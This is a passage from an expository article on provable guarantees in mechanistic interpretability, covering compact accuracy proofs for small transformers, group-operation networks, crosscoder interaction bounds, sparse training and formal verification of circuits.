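Anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but then it will be low. Four of their 102 strategies show the trade-off:

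| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Test simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is also right on the input itself. Checking only the simplified inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

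The shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately. For instance, the copied information depends on the largest number, and the direct contribution depends on the last. The program finds the worst direct contribution to each possible answer and adds it to the copied information, rather than adding the two for every pair of numbers. However, the last number also affects the attention, so the worst cases for different parts may require different last numbers.

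This is the dependency problem again. For a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), Gross and colleagues correct for it by averaging g over z for each y, moving this average from g to f, and then adding the minimums of the two functions.

If f = x + 10y and g = z − 10y, where each variable is 0 or 1, then f + g = x + z, which has a minimum of 0. Adding the separate minimums of f and g, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. The average of g over z is 1/2 − 10y. Moving this average from g to f turns f into x + 1/2 and g into z − 1/2, whose minimums, 1/2 and −1/2, add up to the true minimum of 0. This correction works well when g depends mostly on y and only slightly on z. In the transformers, it doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of computation. Purification, from the previous section, moves averages between the terms of a GA2M in a similar way.

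Errors that grow through composition caused more trouble. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and the largest component of this product was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, so keeping only that component causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

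### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the same approach to settle a disagreement between two earlier research teams about how a certain kind of network works. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs.

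Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed and built an idealised network from it. Their program calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than any possible difference, the real network must be right. The idealised network's symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs.

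The proof ran three times as fast as testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This suggests that those explanations were incomplete, although there may be a proof that they did not find.

Writing such a proof by hand for each network takes a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could produce it from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to describe many layers. The proof uses the formula above to add up errors from layer to layer. One source of error is that features interact when they reach the same neuron. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results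 would give 3.

With current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are too loose to guarantee anything, but they are informative within a single MLP layer.

### Training for separable parts

The same paper uses the interaction error to train crosscoders whose features overlap less. The training penalizes every feature's contribution to a neuron except the largest one on each input. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest contribution normally makes up 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activations almost as well.

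The researchers then removed every feature except the largest one at each neuron. In the model's middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance, while an ordinary one kept 10%. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the complete crosscoder. These features are nearly separate at each neuron, but the largest feature can change from one input to the next, and different features may still depend on the same inputs.

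Another approach is to train the network to be sparse. In a weight-sparse transformer, most of the weights are zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. Gauderis and colleagues cite these networks and parameter decomposition as successful ways of shortening a network's description, but warn that the parts of a shorter description can be harder for people to interpret. They also note that a weight-sparse transformer is a new model that researchers analyse directly, not an explanation of an existing one.

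Sparse weights make disjoint variables possible but do not guarantee them. If every unit uses four others, a unit five layers up can depend on as many as 4⁵ = 1,024 inputs. A network that satisfied Rule 2 throughout could use each unit's output only once. Training for sparsity does not impose this limit, and reusing a result often takes the least computation.

### Checking a part against the whole network

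Researchers can also prove that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is enough to reproduce the full network's behaviour. They usually test a circuit by fixing all the other activations at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the outputs agree, within a chosen tolerance, on every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly changed versions of an image.

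To check whether a circuit agrees with the full network, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. The input has to be shared because separate ranges for the two outputs would not show that they are equal, just as subtracting the range of x from itself does not show that x − x is 0. In experiments on image models, they found that even tiny changes to an input could make circuits chosen by sampling stop agreeing with the network.

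Testing components one at a time can also misidentify which ones a circuit needs. In one of their examples, a circuit combines three true-or-false components, x₂, x₁ and x₁, using "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output, which makes both look essential, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Components with disjoint variables could not cancel each other like this.

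Proofs of this kind have covered larger models only after the models were modified. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and replaces one mechanism with a short symbolic program. It then verifies a circuit with three connections in the modified model, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The result does not apply to the original GPT-2.

Gross and colleagues suggest a different response to loose bounds, which is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, since small unrelated errors often partly cancel. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights in this way. Trained networks remain an open problem because their weights contain structure that such an estimate has to take into account, and finding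 that structure will probably require information about how the training went.
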